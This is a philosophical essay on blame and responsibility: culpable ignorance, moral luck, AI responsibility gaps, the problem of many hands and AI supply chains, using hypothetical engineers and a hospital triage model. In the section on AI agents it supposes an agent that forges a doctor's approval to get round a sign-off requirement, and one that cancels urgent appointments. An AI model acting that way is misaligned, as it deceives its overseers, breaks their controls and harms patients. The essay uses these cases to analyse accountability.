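
Accountability has a different meaning in writing about institutions, where it means that someone must explain her conduct to a body that can question and judge her. A review board can hold Clara to account in that sense and conclude that she deserves no blame. Shoemaker's attributability also differs from the "moral attributability" of Porter and colleagues, which does not depend on a person's character.

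Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, replies to Shoemaker that there is only one kind of moral responsibility, which is being open to demands to justify oneself. Even if Smith is right, Shoemaker's three questions need different evidence. Clara's record over several years is evidence about her character, and her reasons for skipping this check are evidence about her judgement. Whether she warned the hospital that nobody had checked the program might be evidence about her regard for patients.

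### Ignorance that is a person's own fault

Clara could truthfully offer the same excuse as Ruth, that she did not know about the flaw. But unlike Ruth's, Clara's ignorance very probably resulted from her own choice. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such a choice a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant that what she does later is wrong. Others can then trace the blame for the later act back to the earlier one.

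Tracing works only if Clara had control over whether she ran the check, was wrong to skip it, and is to blame for skipping it. Skipping it must also have caused her ignorance. If the check could never have revealed this flaw, Clara would still be to blame for skipping it, but not for her ignorance of the flaw.

Most philosophers think culpable ignorance does not fully excuse a person, though it may reduce the blame. An engineer who found the flaw and released the program anyway would deserve more blame than Clara.

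Ruth could also have run the program on 10,000 records, and she would almost certainly have found the flaw. Rosen discusses a similar case in which Ed, a walker, unknowingly strays onto private land. Ed could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office beforehand, but walkers have no duty to do that. If he watched for signs and still missed them, he is not to blame. Blame depends on whether he did what morality requires of people in his position, not on whether he did everything possible. The law of negligence uses a similar standard of reasonable care.

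Rosen adds that experts who make high-stakes decisions can be at fault for not knowing something that is very hard to find out. This makes Ruth's excuse weaker. A check that misses a dangerous flaw 4% of the time may be adequate for a program that recommends films, but probably not for one that recommends doses. If Ruth had reason to think 1,000 records were too few, following the usual practice would not clear her of blame.

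### Rosen's regress

Rosen has also used tracing to argue that people deserve blame far less often than others suppose. Michael Zimmerman published a similar argument in 1997, and Rosen developed his own most fully in 2004. It runs as follows:

1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. She is to blame for her ignorance only if it results from something she did or failed to do earlier, for which she is to blame. This is because people cannot simply decide what to believe.
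3. She is to blame for the earlier act only if she knew at the time that she should not do it. If she did not know, the first two steps apply again.
4. So all blame must begin with someone acting against her own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia.

Suppose Clara thought it was fine to skip the check because her last five releases had passed it. On Rosen's argument, she is to blame only if that belief was her fault. Perhaps she believed it because she had never read the safety manual, and she had not read it because a senior colleague told her nobody did. We could trace the reasons for her belief back through her whole career without finding a moment when she knew she was doing wrong.

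Rosen applies the argument to ignorance of right and wrong as well as of facts. One of his examples is an American father in about 1952 who saves for his sons' education but not his daughters', because everyone he respects thinks this is normal. The father treats his daughters unfairly, but Rosen thinks it unreasonable to blame him. An engineer whose whole company believed that speed mattered more than testing might have a similar defence. Rosen also doubts that anyone can confidently tell whether a person acted against her own judgement, and concludes that people should suspend judgement about blame.

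FitzPatrick finds this last doubt exaggerated. People often know they are doing something they should not, as he does when he eats a third helping of ice cream despite his cholesterol. Feeling guilty at the time or hiding the act is evidence of this knowledge. If Clara recorded the check as passed, she probably knew that skipping it was wrong, though she may have known only that others would think so.

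FitzPatrick's main reply is to reject the third step. He asks what others could reasonably have expected the person to do about her ignorance, given her abilities and opportunities. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who thinks his conduct is merely aggressive. Potter would never rely on a single source with a stake in the matter for advice about the stock market, yet he dismisses every criticism of his morals. FitzPatrick holds that Potter's ignorance is culpable because it comes from arrogance and laziness, even if Potter never knowingly did wrong.

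Levy objects that this is unfair to Potter, who sees no reason to question his views and so could not rationally have decided to question them. The objection has some force in Potter's case but little in Clara's. As an engineer, she knows what tests are for, and she did not need a new moral outlook to see that the sixth check was still necessary after five successful ones. In another reply that fits her case, Alexander Guerrero argues that a person can be to blame for doing something she merely suspects may be wrong.

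Philosophers who follow Strawson reject the argument more completely. For them, Clara's indifference to patients is enough for blame, even if she sincerely believed she was doing nothing wrong. But this account does not cover someone who forgets. The philosopher George Sher describes a mother who leaves her dog in a hot car while she deals with an unexpected crisis at her children's school. She loves the dog, but returns hours later to find it unconscious. Many people would blame her, and Sher thinks they are right if she could and should have remembered. On his view, Clara might be to blame even if she had meant to run the check but forgot.

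Rosen's argument is still a useful warning. FitzPatrick himself accepts that people may be blameless when the relevant facts are very hard to discover, or when their culture prevents them from gaining the relevant moral knowledge. An engineer who missed a kind of failure that nobody in her field had described could have a good excuse, even if the failure seemed obvious afterwards.

### Luck and regret

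Ruth's check was adequate by the usual standard, but she still injured someone. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "moral luck", described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander because he hit the child. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. He thought people would rightly try to console the driver, but would doubt him if he accepted the consolation too easily.

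Unlike guilt, agent-regret does not imply that one did wrong. Rosen says that the victim of a blameless driver is morally obliged to forgive him. But Strawson thinks forgiveness is for people whose attitude deserved resentment, which suggests that if Ruth's attitude did not, her patient has nothing to forgive. Ruth still has reason to visit the patient and to warn other companies that use the model, and it would be odd if she felt no more need to do so than a stranger would.

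Clara has been lucky. If her hospital had kept the program and a patient had been injured, many people would blame her far more harshly, though her choice would have been the same. Thomas Nagel called this luck in how things turn out. Blaming people more because of it conflicts with the idea that they deserve blame only for what they control. Similarly, Raphael Max and Matthias Uhl reported in 2023 that people judged identical investment decisions to be less moral when the investments lost money.

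Susan Wolf proposes a compromise in which outsiders should blame equally careless people equally, but the one who caused harm should accept more responsibility. Zimmerman distinguishes how much a person is to blame from how many things she is to blame for. On his view, if Clara's program had injured a patient, she would have been to blame for the injury as well as for skipping the check, but she would not have been a worse engineer or person. This view fits the control condition and still explains why she would owe the patient an apology.

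Companies usually look for someone to blame after an injury, so they would question Ruth and might never hear of Clara. To find Clara, they would have to examine the test records of programs that have not hurt anyone.

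## The argument that AI leaves no one to blame

Ruth's program injured a patient although she had run the usual check, but people could still argue about whether she should have tested more records. Some philosophers expect AI systems to cause harms for which even a thorough inquiry would find nobody at fault, because the system learned to do something that no one chose or foresaw. In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave this problem its name. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. Put together, their argument has four premises:

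1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. AI systems that learn cause some harms that no human being could control or foresee.
3. The AI system cannot deserve blame either.
4. Someone ought to be to blame for these harms.

The first three premises imply that nobody is to blame, and the fourth makes this a responsibility gap and not just a misfortune. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, so morality and law would have to find a way to deal with the gap. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to send autonomous weapons to war.

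### A triage model that learns a harmful rule

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI model to rank waiting patients by urgency. The model keeps learning after installation by comparing its rankings with what happens to the patients. The nurses have always taken people with diabetes and a fever straight to a doctor, because their infections can quickly become dangerous. These patients rarely get worse, so the model learns from their records that diabetes is a sign of low risk. Then the department starts to follow the ranking strictly. Paul, who has diabetes and an infected foot, looks well enough in the waiting room. He waits six hours and later loses his leg.

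The developer had tested the model on records from several hospitals. The hospital reviewed the model's accuracy every month and found that it picked out urgent cases better than the nurses had. Nobody wrote or noticed the rule about diabetes.

All four premises seem to apply. It would be unfair to blame the developer or the hospital for something they could neither control nor foresee. The model formed the rule by itself, so they apparently could do neither. It would be odd to blame the model. Yet Paul lost his leg because of a bad decision, and it seems someone should be to blame.

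### Does blame require control?

Some philosophers reject the first premise. Himmelreich (2019) mentions several in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, including those who believe in moral luck, those who base responsibility on a person's attitudes, and those who trace responsibility back to an earlier act.

But rejecting the premise does little to help Paul find someone to blame. If the developer and the hospital took his safety seriously, his injury does not reflect a bad attitude of theirs. If their earlier decisions were reasonable, there is no fault to trace it back to. Moral luck might make a careless engineer more blameworthy when someone gets hurt, but it is much less plausible that bad luck alone can make a careful engineer blameworthy.

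### Did anyone have control?

Matthias argues that programmers have lost control as their work has changed. Someone who writes a conventional program enters every instruction, so any error is hers and she can find and correct it. A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training adjusts, and the programmer who trains it cannot simply read those numbers to see what it has learned. She has to test it by trying inputs and looking at the results. If the network keeps learning while in use, her tests soon go out of date. When it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable.

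Human supervision does not always solve the problem. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If an expert could confirm every diagnosis, nobody would need the program.

Himmelreich replies that the people in charge have more control than this suggests. On his definition, a person controls whether an outcome occurs if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. By this test, the hospital's managers did not control whether Paul lost his leg, because they could have installed the same model and he might have kept his leg. But they did control whether patients risked being ranked wrongly by the model.

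Control over a risk can be enough for responsibility. Himmelreich imagines a killer with two captives who starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer cannot control which one dies, but nobody would accept this as an excuse.

The managers could also foresee that the model would make some mistakes, and they could estimate roughly how often by testing it. Matthias argues that such figures don't help settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance doesn't rule out errors. But people routinely have to justify risks on the basis of such figures. A doctor who prescribes a drug that harms one patient in 10,000 cannot know which patient it will harm, but we can still ask her why the risk was worth taking.

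Matthias and Sparrow both concede part of this. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings. Sparrow accepts that a commander who orders the use of a merely unpredictable weapon remains responsible, as with long-range artillery. Sparrow's argument concerns weapons with more independence, such as a drone that knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers to frighten others. He compares blaming the drone's programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The triage model has no such aims, so by Sparrow's standard it is closer to the artillery.

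Himmelreich acknowledges that his objection has a limit too. It shows that someone may have to answer for taking a risk, but not that this person deserves blame. In another of his examples, the commander of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The commander must explain the decision and may owe an apology, but is to blame only if the decision was negligent or reckless.

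So the question in Paul's case is whether the risk was reasonable. Engineers who build medical models should know that patients' records reflect their treatment as well as their illness, so they could have foreseen this kind of mistake, even if not the specific rule about diabetes. They could also have checked the model's accuracy separately for patients with each common disease, because a good overall score can hide bad results for a small group. If careful engineers would have done this and the developer didn't, the developer is to blame and there is no gap. If the developer took this care and the harmful rule depended on an obscure combination of 20 measurements, the developer probably has a good excuse.

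### Could the machine be to blame?

Sparrow argues that a machine could be to blame only if people could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy, and to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, so its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death. That would defeat the purpose of sending robots to war.

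Many people think companies can be at fault, though companies do not suffer as people do. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) uses them as a model for AI. He discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran the ferry, but the courts did not seem to hold anyone adequately responsible. List thinks holding the company itself responsible might have avoided this gap.

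List sets three conditions for being fit to be held responsible. An agent must be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements. It must have the information needed to make those judgements, or reasonable access to that information. It must also have control over its choices. A company can meet these conditions if, for example, it has an ethics committee that listens to criticism and can change what the company does. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet them too. But he warns against calling a system responsible merely because no human being is, just as a hurricane is not responsible for its damage merely because no human being is.

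One reply is that companies can respond to moral reasons only because their members can, and an AI system has no members. List answers that it matters whether the system responds to reasons, not how. This is a fair answer about what is possible, but the triage model does not meet that condition because it cannot consider whether a ranking is wrong.

Chatbots are a harder case because they can discuss right and wrong at length, but fluent answers are weak evidence that they meet List's first condition. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* similarly criticises current evaluations for looking mainly at behaviour, and argues that trustworthy agency also requires intentional action and the ability to understand norms. The third premise is therefore true of the triage model but may not be true of every future system.

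### Should someone be to blame?

People often suffer harm for which nobody is to blame. Matthias himself gives the example of a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. The technician on Earth could not have prevented it, so nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Anyone who accepts this but thinks someone must be to blame for Paul's injury has to explain how the two cases differ.

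Sparrow's explanation applies to war. He argues that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them and no one takes responsibility, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. His point about disrespect is persuasive when an army sets out to kill, but a hospital that was trying to treat Paul has not shown him that kind of contempt. Paul is entitled to an explanation, but the hospital can give him one even if no one deserves blame.

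Himmelreich offers a more general way to separate responsibility gaps from natural disasters. On his definition, a gap exists if something that can act but cannot be responsible does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would have been. The triage model seems to fit this definition, but the comparison with a human does not show that blame is missing. A nurse who kept sending patients with diabetes to the back of the queue would deserve blame for her carelessness or indifference, and the model has no attitude to patients. Himmelreich doubts that all such gaps are morally troubling, and notes that harm done by animals would also fit his definition.

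*Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (Khomkhunsorn, 2025) uses the term "blameless harm" for accidents that nobody intended, could control or caused through negligence. Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own is one such accident. If Paul's injury was another, it is a mistake to insist that somebody must be to blame.

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs or fails someone, as when two patients need the last intensive-care bed. Making such a choice can be a heavy burden. Giving the choice to another person only moves the burden, but giving it to a machine might remove it, if people accept that nobody will be responsible for the result. This argument does not apply to Paul's case, which was not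 tragic in this sense. The model made a mistake, and Paul could have seen a doctor sooner without anyone else losing a leg. Even when a choice is tragic, the patient who does not get the bed can reasonably ask who decided to let a machine choose.

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) argues that technology creates no special gap, because people's practices of holding each other responsible are flexible enough to cope with AI. A defender of the gap could reply that these practices may identify someone to question but no one who deserves blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) traces the dispute to an older one about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactions such as resentment. That seems right, because if blame depends on ill will or indifference, what the people behind the machine cared about matters more than how new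 the machine is.

### Taking responsibility without fault

Other philosophers accept that nobody may be at fault and propose that someone take responsibility anyway. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. They call this "blank check" responsibility. The hospital's chief executive might sign such a promise before the model goes into use.

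The promise could give her a strong reason to be careful, and Paul would know whom to approach. But people cannot make themselves deserve blame by agreeing to it. If a father says "Blame me" after his son breaks a window, he can pay for the glass, but his son is still the one who carelessly threw the ball.

Maximilian Kiener has defended a more modest proposal that avoids this problem. He argues that people can choose to become answerable for harm an AI system causes, even after the harm has happened, without becoming liable to blame or punishment. The chief executive would then owe Paul an explanation and perhaps an apology. Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 for "vicarious responsibility", which Khomkhunsorn describes as an indirect way of assigning responsibility to designers, developers, engineers and operators. These ideas also fit the lorry driver, because he has a special connection to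 the child's death.

As a fallback, List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or people who legally represent it, can be held responsible. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI systems to be moral agents is too onerous. It adds that an agreement to transfer responsibility to a group works only if there are independent grounds for holding that group responsible. Otherwise, a developer could pay a small company with no influence over the model to be responsible for it.

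### Changing the concept

In *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, Himmelreich and Köhler (2022) want philosophers to ask what people should mean by "responsible" instead of whether the responsibility gap exists. They show that whether it exists depends on choices about concepts, such as whether responsibility requires control and how much control is enough. Studying how people now use the word will not settle these choices, because its current meaning may not be the best one. They suggest looking at what the concept is for, which includes giving people what they deserve and encouraging them to behave well. If a revised concept could serve these purposes equally well without creating gaps, there would be a reason to adopt it.

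The jobs can conflict. A rule that made the developer responsible for every error of the triage model might encourage better testing. But if "responsible" still implied that the developer deserved blame, the rule would be unfair to careful engineers, and a new definition would not make it fair. If the word implied only that the developer must explain and repair the harm, the rule could be fair, but it would leave open whether anyone was to blame. The proposal is most useful for making people say which of these two meanings they want.

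### Four gaps instead of one

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that people use "responsibility gap" for four different problems. They use "culpability" to mean blameworthiness. They use "accountability" broadly, and only their public accountability gap clearly involves a forum to which someone owes an account.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in Paul's case |
|---|---|---|
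| Culpability gap | Someone who can fairly be blamed | Everyone took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability gap | People who can understand and explain their own part in what happened | The doctor on duty cannot tell Paul why he waited |
| Public accountability gap | An explanation from a public body to citizens | A public hospital cannot explain its rankings to an inquiry |
| Active responsibility gap | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Nobody thinks it is their job to look for harmful rules |

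Closing one gap can leave the others open. Suppose an investigator finds that an engineer ignored a warning about patients with diabetes. That closes the culpability gap, but the doctor still cannot explain the rankings, and nobody is looking for the next harmful rule. If the hospital then buys software that shows the reasons for each ranking, doctors can give explanations, but someone still has to examine the rankings for patterns. Even if the hospital gives a trained analyst this duty and enough time, she may miss a harmful rule through no fault of her own. The culpability gap would then reopen, although the hospital would be safer than before.

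Khomkhunsorn thinks that the culpability gap does not exist and that the gaps in accountability and active responsibility are more urgent. People who rely heavily on an AI system may come to feel that its results are not theirs, which the researcher Mary Cummings calls a "moral buffer". To counter this, Khomkhunsorn recommends a condition from work on "meaningful human control", that a system's actions must be traceable to people who understand the system and their own responsibility for it. Meeting this condition would help the hospital more than searching for someone to blame, because most of the work is done before anyone gets hurt.

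### AI agents

AI agents further weaken people's control over particular actions, because they take many steps that no one approves. But they also give people more decisions to answer for, such as what goal to set and which tools to allow. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* distinguishes goals that an agent reaches once from constraints that it must respect all the time. Suppose a hospital manager gives an agent the goal of shortening the waiting list by Friday, but omits the constraint that it must leave urgent appointments alone. If the agent cancels some of them, the manager's omission is an ordinary human mistake, and an easy one to foresee.

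Adding the constraint might not be enough. The same article notes that safety-critical systems may need to fail no more than about once in 100 million hours of operation, a rate that AI components alone cannot guarantee. It also criticizes institutions for publishing requirements for AI without the engineering methods to meet them. A hospital that lets an agent cancel appointments therefore has good reason to expect the agent will sometimes cancel the wrong ones.

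Kiener (2025) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, in which many people are responsible for the same harm. This is plausible for AI agents. The manager wrote the agent's instruction, the hospital gave it access to the appointments, and a developer trained it. The difficulty would then be working out what each of them owes, more than finding someone responsible.

Sparrow's argument has more force if an agent knowingly breaks a rule. Suppose the hospital's agent must get a doctor's approval for each cancellation, but the doctor is slow to reply, so the agent forges the approval. A clerk who did this would be to blame for deceit, but the agent may be unable to deserve blame, and nobody at the hospital wanted the forgery. Himmelreich's reply also covers this case, because people who deploy a system take the risk that it will pursue the wrong aim, just as they take the risk that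 it will make a factual mistake. Developers who have seen agents forge approvals cannot call the next forgery unforeseeable, though the first one might still surprise careful people.

### The version that survives

The argument shows only that when people develop, test and deploy a learning system with reasonable care, it may still do harm for which nobody deserves blame. The same is true of drugs and surgery, and it does not make their use wrong. Sparrow's stronger conclusion may hold for weapons that act on aims of their own, because we have a special reason to want someone to be responsible for deliberate killing. Neither he nor Matthias gives a comparable reason for hospitals.

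This modest version of the argument does not support a company that just says "the algorithm did it", an excuse that California no longer accepts as a defence in civil cases. The company chose to run the risk, so it should have to show that the risk was reasonable and that it looked for the kinds of error it could expect. There is often no settled standard for how hard a company must look for errors in systems that learn. If engineers do not yet agree that they should test a triage model separately on patients with diabetes, Paul will find it hard to prove that the developer was careless. Once his injury is known, the next developer will have a much weaker excuse for skipping that test.

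## Responsibility shared among many people and companies

So far, Paul's case has involved one developer and one hospital, each either careful or careless, but real inquiries often find several small lapses. Suppose the company that prepared the training records knew that nurses had always rushed patients with diabetes and a fever to a doctor, but did not write this down. An engineer at the developer skipped a separate test on patients with diabetes because she thought the hospital would run one. A hospital analyst noticed that these patients were waiting longer and assumed the cause was a busy winter. None of them did anything terrible, but Paul might have kept his leg if any one of them had done a little more.

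Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Sometimes nobody did enough to deserve blame for the harm. In Paul's case, misreading a waiting time seems far too small a fault to deserve blame for the loss of a leg. At other times somebody does deserve blame, but nobody can find out who. For example, an engineer might have seen a warning about diabetes and deleted it using a password that 12 people shared.

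Better records would help an inquiry find the engineer who deleted the warning, but they would not help with the three small lapses, because the inquiry could know exactly what everyone did and still find no one whose fault was serious enough to match the injury.

### How far individual blame can go

Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that inquiries give up too early on holding individuals responsible because they accept weak excuses. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excuses one person, it also excuses everyone who might have taken her place, so nobody is responsible. Another is that a manager could not have foreseen a particular mistake by her staff. Thompson replies that, to be responsible, she only needs to have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. A manager who rewards engineers for speed alone should expect some of them to skip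 tests.

He also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. After an oil spill, it may be possible to name the people who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well, even if it is impossible to name anyone responsible for all the environmental damage. Similarly, an inquiry could ask who is responsible for the missing test on patients with diabetes.

Thompson concedes that even after an inquiry has blamed everyone as much as is fair, the harm may be far greater than all their faults combined. This is a problem only if blame has to add up to the harm, and Clara's lucky escape suggests that it does not. Compensation is different, because Paul needs enough money to live with his injury however small each person's fault was.

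### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making people less likely to accept responsibility for harm that was their fault, and she named four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, concludes that machine learning makes all four harder to overcome.

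| Barrier | Nissenbaum's point in 1996 | What machine learning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Several teams, outside software suppliers and hardware makers contribute to one system | Developers build on models trained elsewhere, which already had many contributors |
| Bugs | People treat software errors as natural hazards | Some errors are a normal result of statistical methods |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine and stop looking for human faults | People blame the model's error rate, or chance |
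| Ownership without liability | Companies claim strong rights over software but disclaim liability for it | Companies cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out |

Cooper and colleagues illustrate two of the barriers with a model that detects skin cancer and is right 94% of the time in tests. If the model misses a patient's tumour, the developer can say that it never promised more than 94%. If the model does much worse in use than in tests, the developer can call this a bug, even if the real cause was negligence. The developer can also switch from one excuse to the other when the first fails.

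As with the triage model, the error rate is a good excuse only if the people who decided to use the model can defend that decision, for example by showing that doctors miss more tumours without it.

The example of fairness suggests that the barriers can be weakened. Many researchers came to expect developers to look for and correct discrimination by AI models, rather than dismiss it as an unavoidable result of biased historical data. Cooper and colleagues want the same to happen with other errors, and suggest audits at each stage of development instead of only at the end. An audit of Paul's hospital records, before anyone trained a model on them, might have examined how the nurses had treated each group of patients. The paper argues from examples, so it cannot show how often companies rely on these excuses or how often the excuses succeed.

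### Blaming the company

When no employee did enough to deserve blame, the company itself may deserve it. The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can be a moral agent, because its organisation chart and rules turn what employees do into decisions that the company makes for its own reasons. As the crewless ship's owner showed, a company can also contain more knowledge than any one member has. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their work on group agency, add that a company can reach a decision that most of the people making it would reject.

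Suppose three reviewers decide whether a company should release a medical model. The company's rule is to release a model only if its benefit is high and its risk is low.

| Reviewer | Is the benefit high? | Is the risk low? | Would this reviewer release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imran | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lotte | Yes | No | No |
| Marek | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The reviewers reject the release two to one if they vote on it directly. If they instead vote on benefit and risk separately and then apply the rule, the company releases the model, although only Imran thinks it should.

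The company has a reason to vote on the two questions separately, because otherwise it would have to tell its customers that the benefit is high and the risk is low, that it releases models when both are true, and that it will not release this one. A company that wants to give consistent reasons for its decisions therefore cannot always follow the conclusion that most of its reviewers reach. List and Pettit infer that a group can have judgements of its own, which nobody can work out simply from its members' judgements.

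If the model injures a patient in the way Lotte feared, it would be strange to blame her, since she thought the model too dangerous. Marek misjudged the risk but would not have released the model either. Imran wanted the release but was in the minority. If he and Marek had reasonable evidence that the risk was low, perhaps none of the three is to blame. But the company decided to release the model, so it makes sense to ask the company to justify that decision.

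Even with this vote, the company would deserve blame only if it also met List's conditions, including the ability to judge whether its choices are right or wrong. Individuals may still be to blame too. Somebody chose the voting procedure and could have added a rule that the reviewers must discuss a release again if most of them oppose it. Lotte could have pointed out the problem when she saw the result.

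Thompson similarly objects to blaming only the organisation, because this treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all, whatever each of them did. He accepts that courts and regulators should fine organisations, and thinks they can do so whether or not an organisation is a moral agent. Individuals also feel the effects of the fine and have to carry out any reforms.

*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) describes how the commission that investigated the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals. One of its chairmen later said that a list of culprits would have destroyed the commission. Its report therefore contained findings such as "information was not shared", which do not identify who should have shared it. Thompson argues that nobody can redesign a job without knowing which decisions the person in it made and what else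 she could have done. This is a good reason to name people even when they have an excuse, though witnesses may say less if they expect to be named.

Thompson's own solution is to appoint overseers who must look for faults in how an organisation works and correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, others will know whom to blame, even for a disaster to which hundreds of people contributed. Thompson admits that the overseers' need for independence conflicts with their need for inside knowledge, which often comes from friendships with the people they oversee. His solution also depends on someone having authority over the whole process, but in Paul's case three separate organisations made mistakes.

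### Harm as someone else's job

Most AI systems have a supply chain, in which some companies provide data, models or computing power and others turn them into products. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) found that many developers sincerely see their position this way.

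Researchers interviewed 27 people who work on AI in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals, as well as university researchers and contributors to open-source projects, whose code anyone can use. All but one were men. The interviews, most of which lasted about an hour, covered which harms the participants thought they had the power and the duty to address.

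Participants usually acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought preventing it was someone else's job. One, who made general-purpose tools, compared himself to a man who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer uses to make gun barrels. "I didn't make the gun", he said. Another had built a machine translation demonstration from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the software he had built on, and thought the client who deployed a translation service should deal with bias. A third led a technical team making virtual-reality products for the defence industry. He worked much closer to the people who would use the products, but was glad that programme managers stood between his engineers and the customers.

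Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. A programmer can use a part without knowing how it works, and its maker need not know what she uses it for. This makes large systems possible, but it means few people know enough to connect a part with the harm it may do. The wish to grow has a similar effect. One participant knew all his current clients and was confident that none did anything harmful, but he expected to lose track once there were 10,000 of them.

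The participants' language sometimes hid their own choices. The man who built the translation demonstration said that the data "was taken from official available sources", though he could have chosen other data. Thompson criticises the same habit in the report on the 2001 attacks.

Some participants did act on what they knew. One team removed parts of its face-detection software that would have made it easy to adapt the software to identify people. Another participant watched footage of garment workers whom a client wanted to track, and saw that they worked from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went away. In both cases, developers influenced what others could do with their work, although they could not fully control it.

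Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, and what people say in an interview may differ from what they do at work. But the study explains how a company can give every engineer an ethics checklist and still have nobody feel responsible for the answers. Several teams passed the paperwork to contractors, who knew less about the system.

A toolmaker cannot foresee every use of his tool, and it would be unfair to blame him for each one. But by Thompson's standard, to be responsible he needs only to foresee the kind of harm that is likely, and he can make that harm harder to cause.

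Widder and Nafus suggest three ways forward. Companies could keep modularity but pass on a document where each developer adds what she knows about a model's flaws. They could also strengthen the links between companies, for instance by using contracts and having customers question suppliers about their data. Or they could give up modularity and build systems with the people who will use them. One team that did this met regularly with community health workers for more than a year and a half to design a patient intake form. That may be worthwhile for a clinic, but it is hard to imagine for a model with millions of users. Stronger links seem the most practical option for Paul's hospital, which could have refused to buy the triage model until the developer explained where the records came from.

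### Who supplies whom

A buyer can question its suppliers only if it knows who they are. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to find this out from public documents. They started with 36 major providers of AI models and searched for news articles, press releases and company blogs about their deals, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. The resulting network links about 9,700 companies, public bodies and other actors through sales, investments, partnerships and regulation.

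The network contains chains that an ordinary user would never see. According to one entry, the Chinese company ByteDance got access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. If a ByteDance product built on such a model harmed someone, an investigator might need to question all three companies.

Cen and colleagues checked 50 entries by hand. They found 45 correct in every detail they examined and one partly wrong, and they could not check the other four. The larger weakness is that the documents are mostly in English, concentrate on the biggest providers and omit private agreements, which may settle who has to test what. An investigator can therefore use the map to help decide whom to question, but not to determine who was at fault.

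Even with a complete map, a deployer may not know about a risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: a supplier may keep the risk secret, may not know about it either, or may provide a part that becomes dangerous only in combination with another company's part. Contracts can deal with secrecy, but only tests of the finished system are likely to reveal a dangerous combination. The paper proposes keeping the main responsibility with the deployer, while giving suppliers duties that match their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This seems fairer than making the deployer answer for everything.

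Some suppliers may be too powerful for this to work. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research, supply chains are consolidating around a few providers that may become "too big to fail". A hospital, for example, can hardly threaten to leave a provider that all its software depends on.

### Young's social connection model

Some harms cannot be traced to a particular lapse. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed her "social connection model" for these cases, and her best-known example is the sweatshop. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt does not mistreat the person who sewed it. The shop and the factory owner can both point to competitors who would undercut them if they paid more, and the government may fear that stricter rules would drive the factories abroad. Young accepted that some owners and officials are to blame, but she thought punishing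 them would not change the arrangements that keep the workers poor.

In another of her examples, a single mother called Sandy has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. She finds a small flat she could just afford, but she cannot pay the three months' rent the landlord wants as a deposit. Sandy may become homeless even though everyone she deals with has followed the law and treated her decently.

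On Young's model, everyone whose actions help sustain such an injustice shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility is forward-looking, meaning that the shopper ought to join others in trying to improve the workers' conditions, not that she is guilty. How much each person ought to do depends on their power, how much they benefit and how well they can organise. Even the workers share the responsibility, because they know the conditions best and have the strongest interest in changing them.

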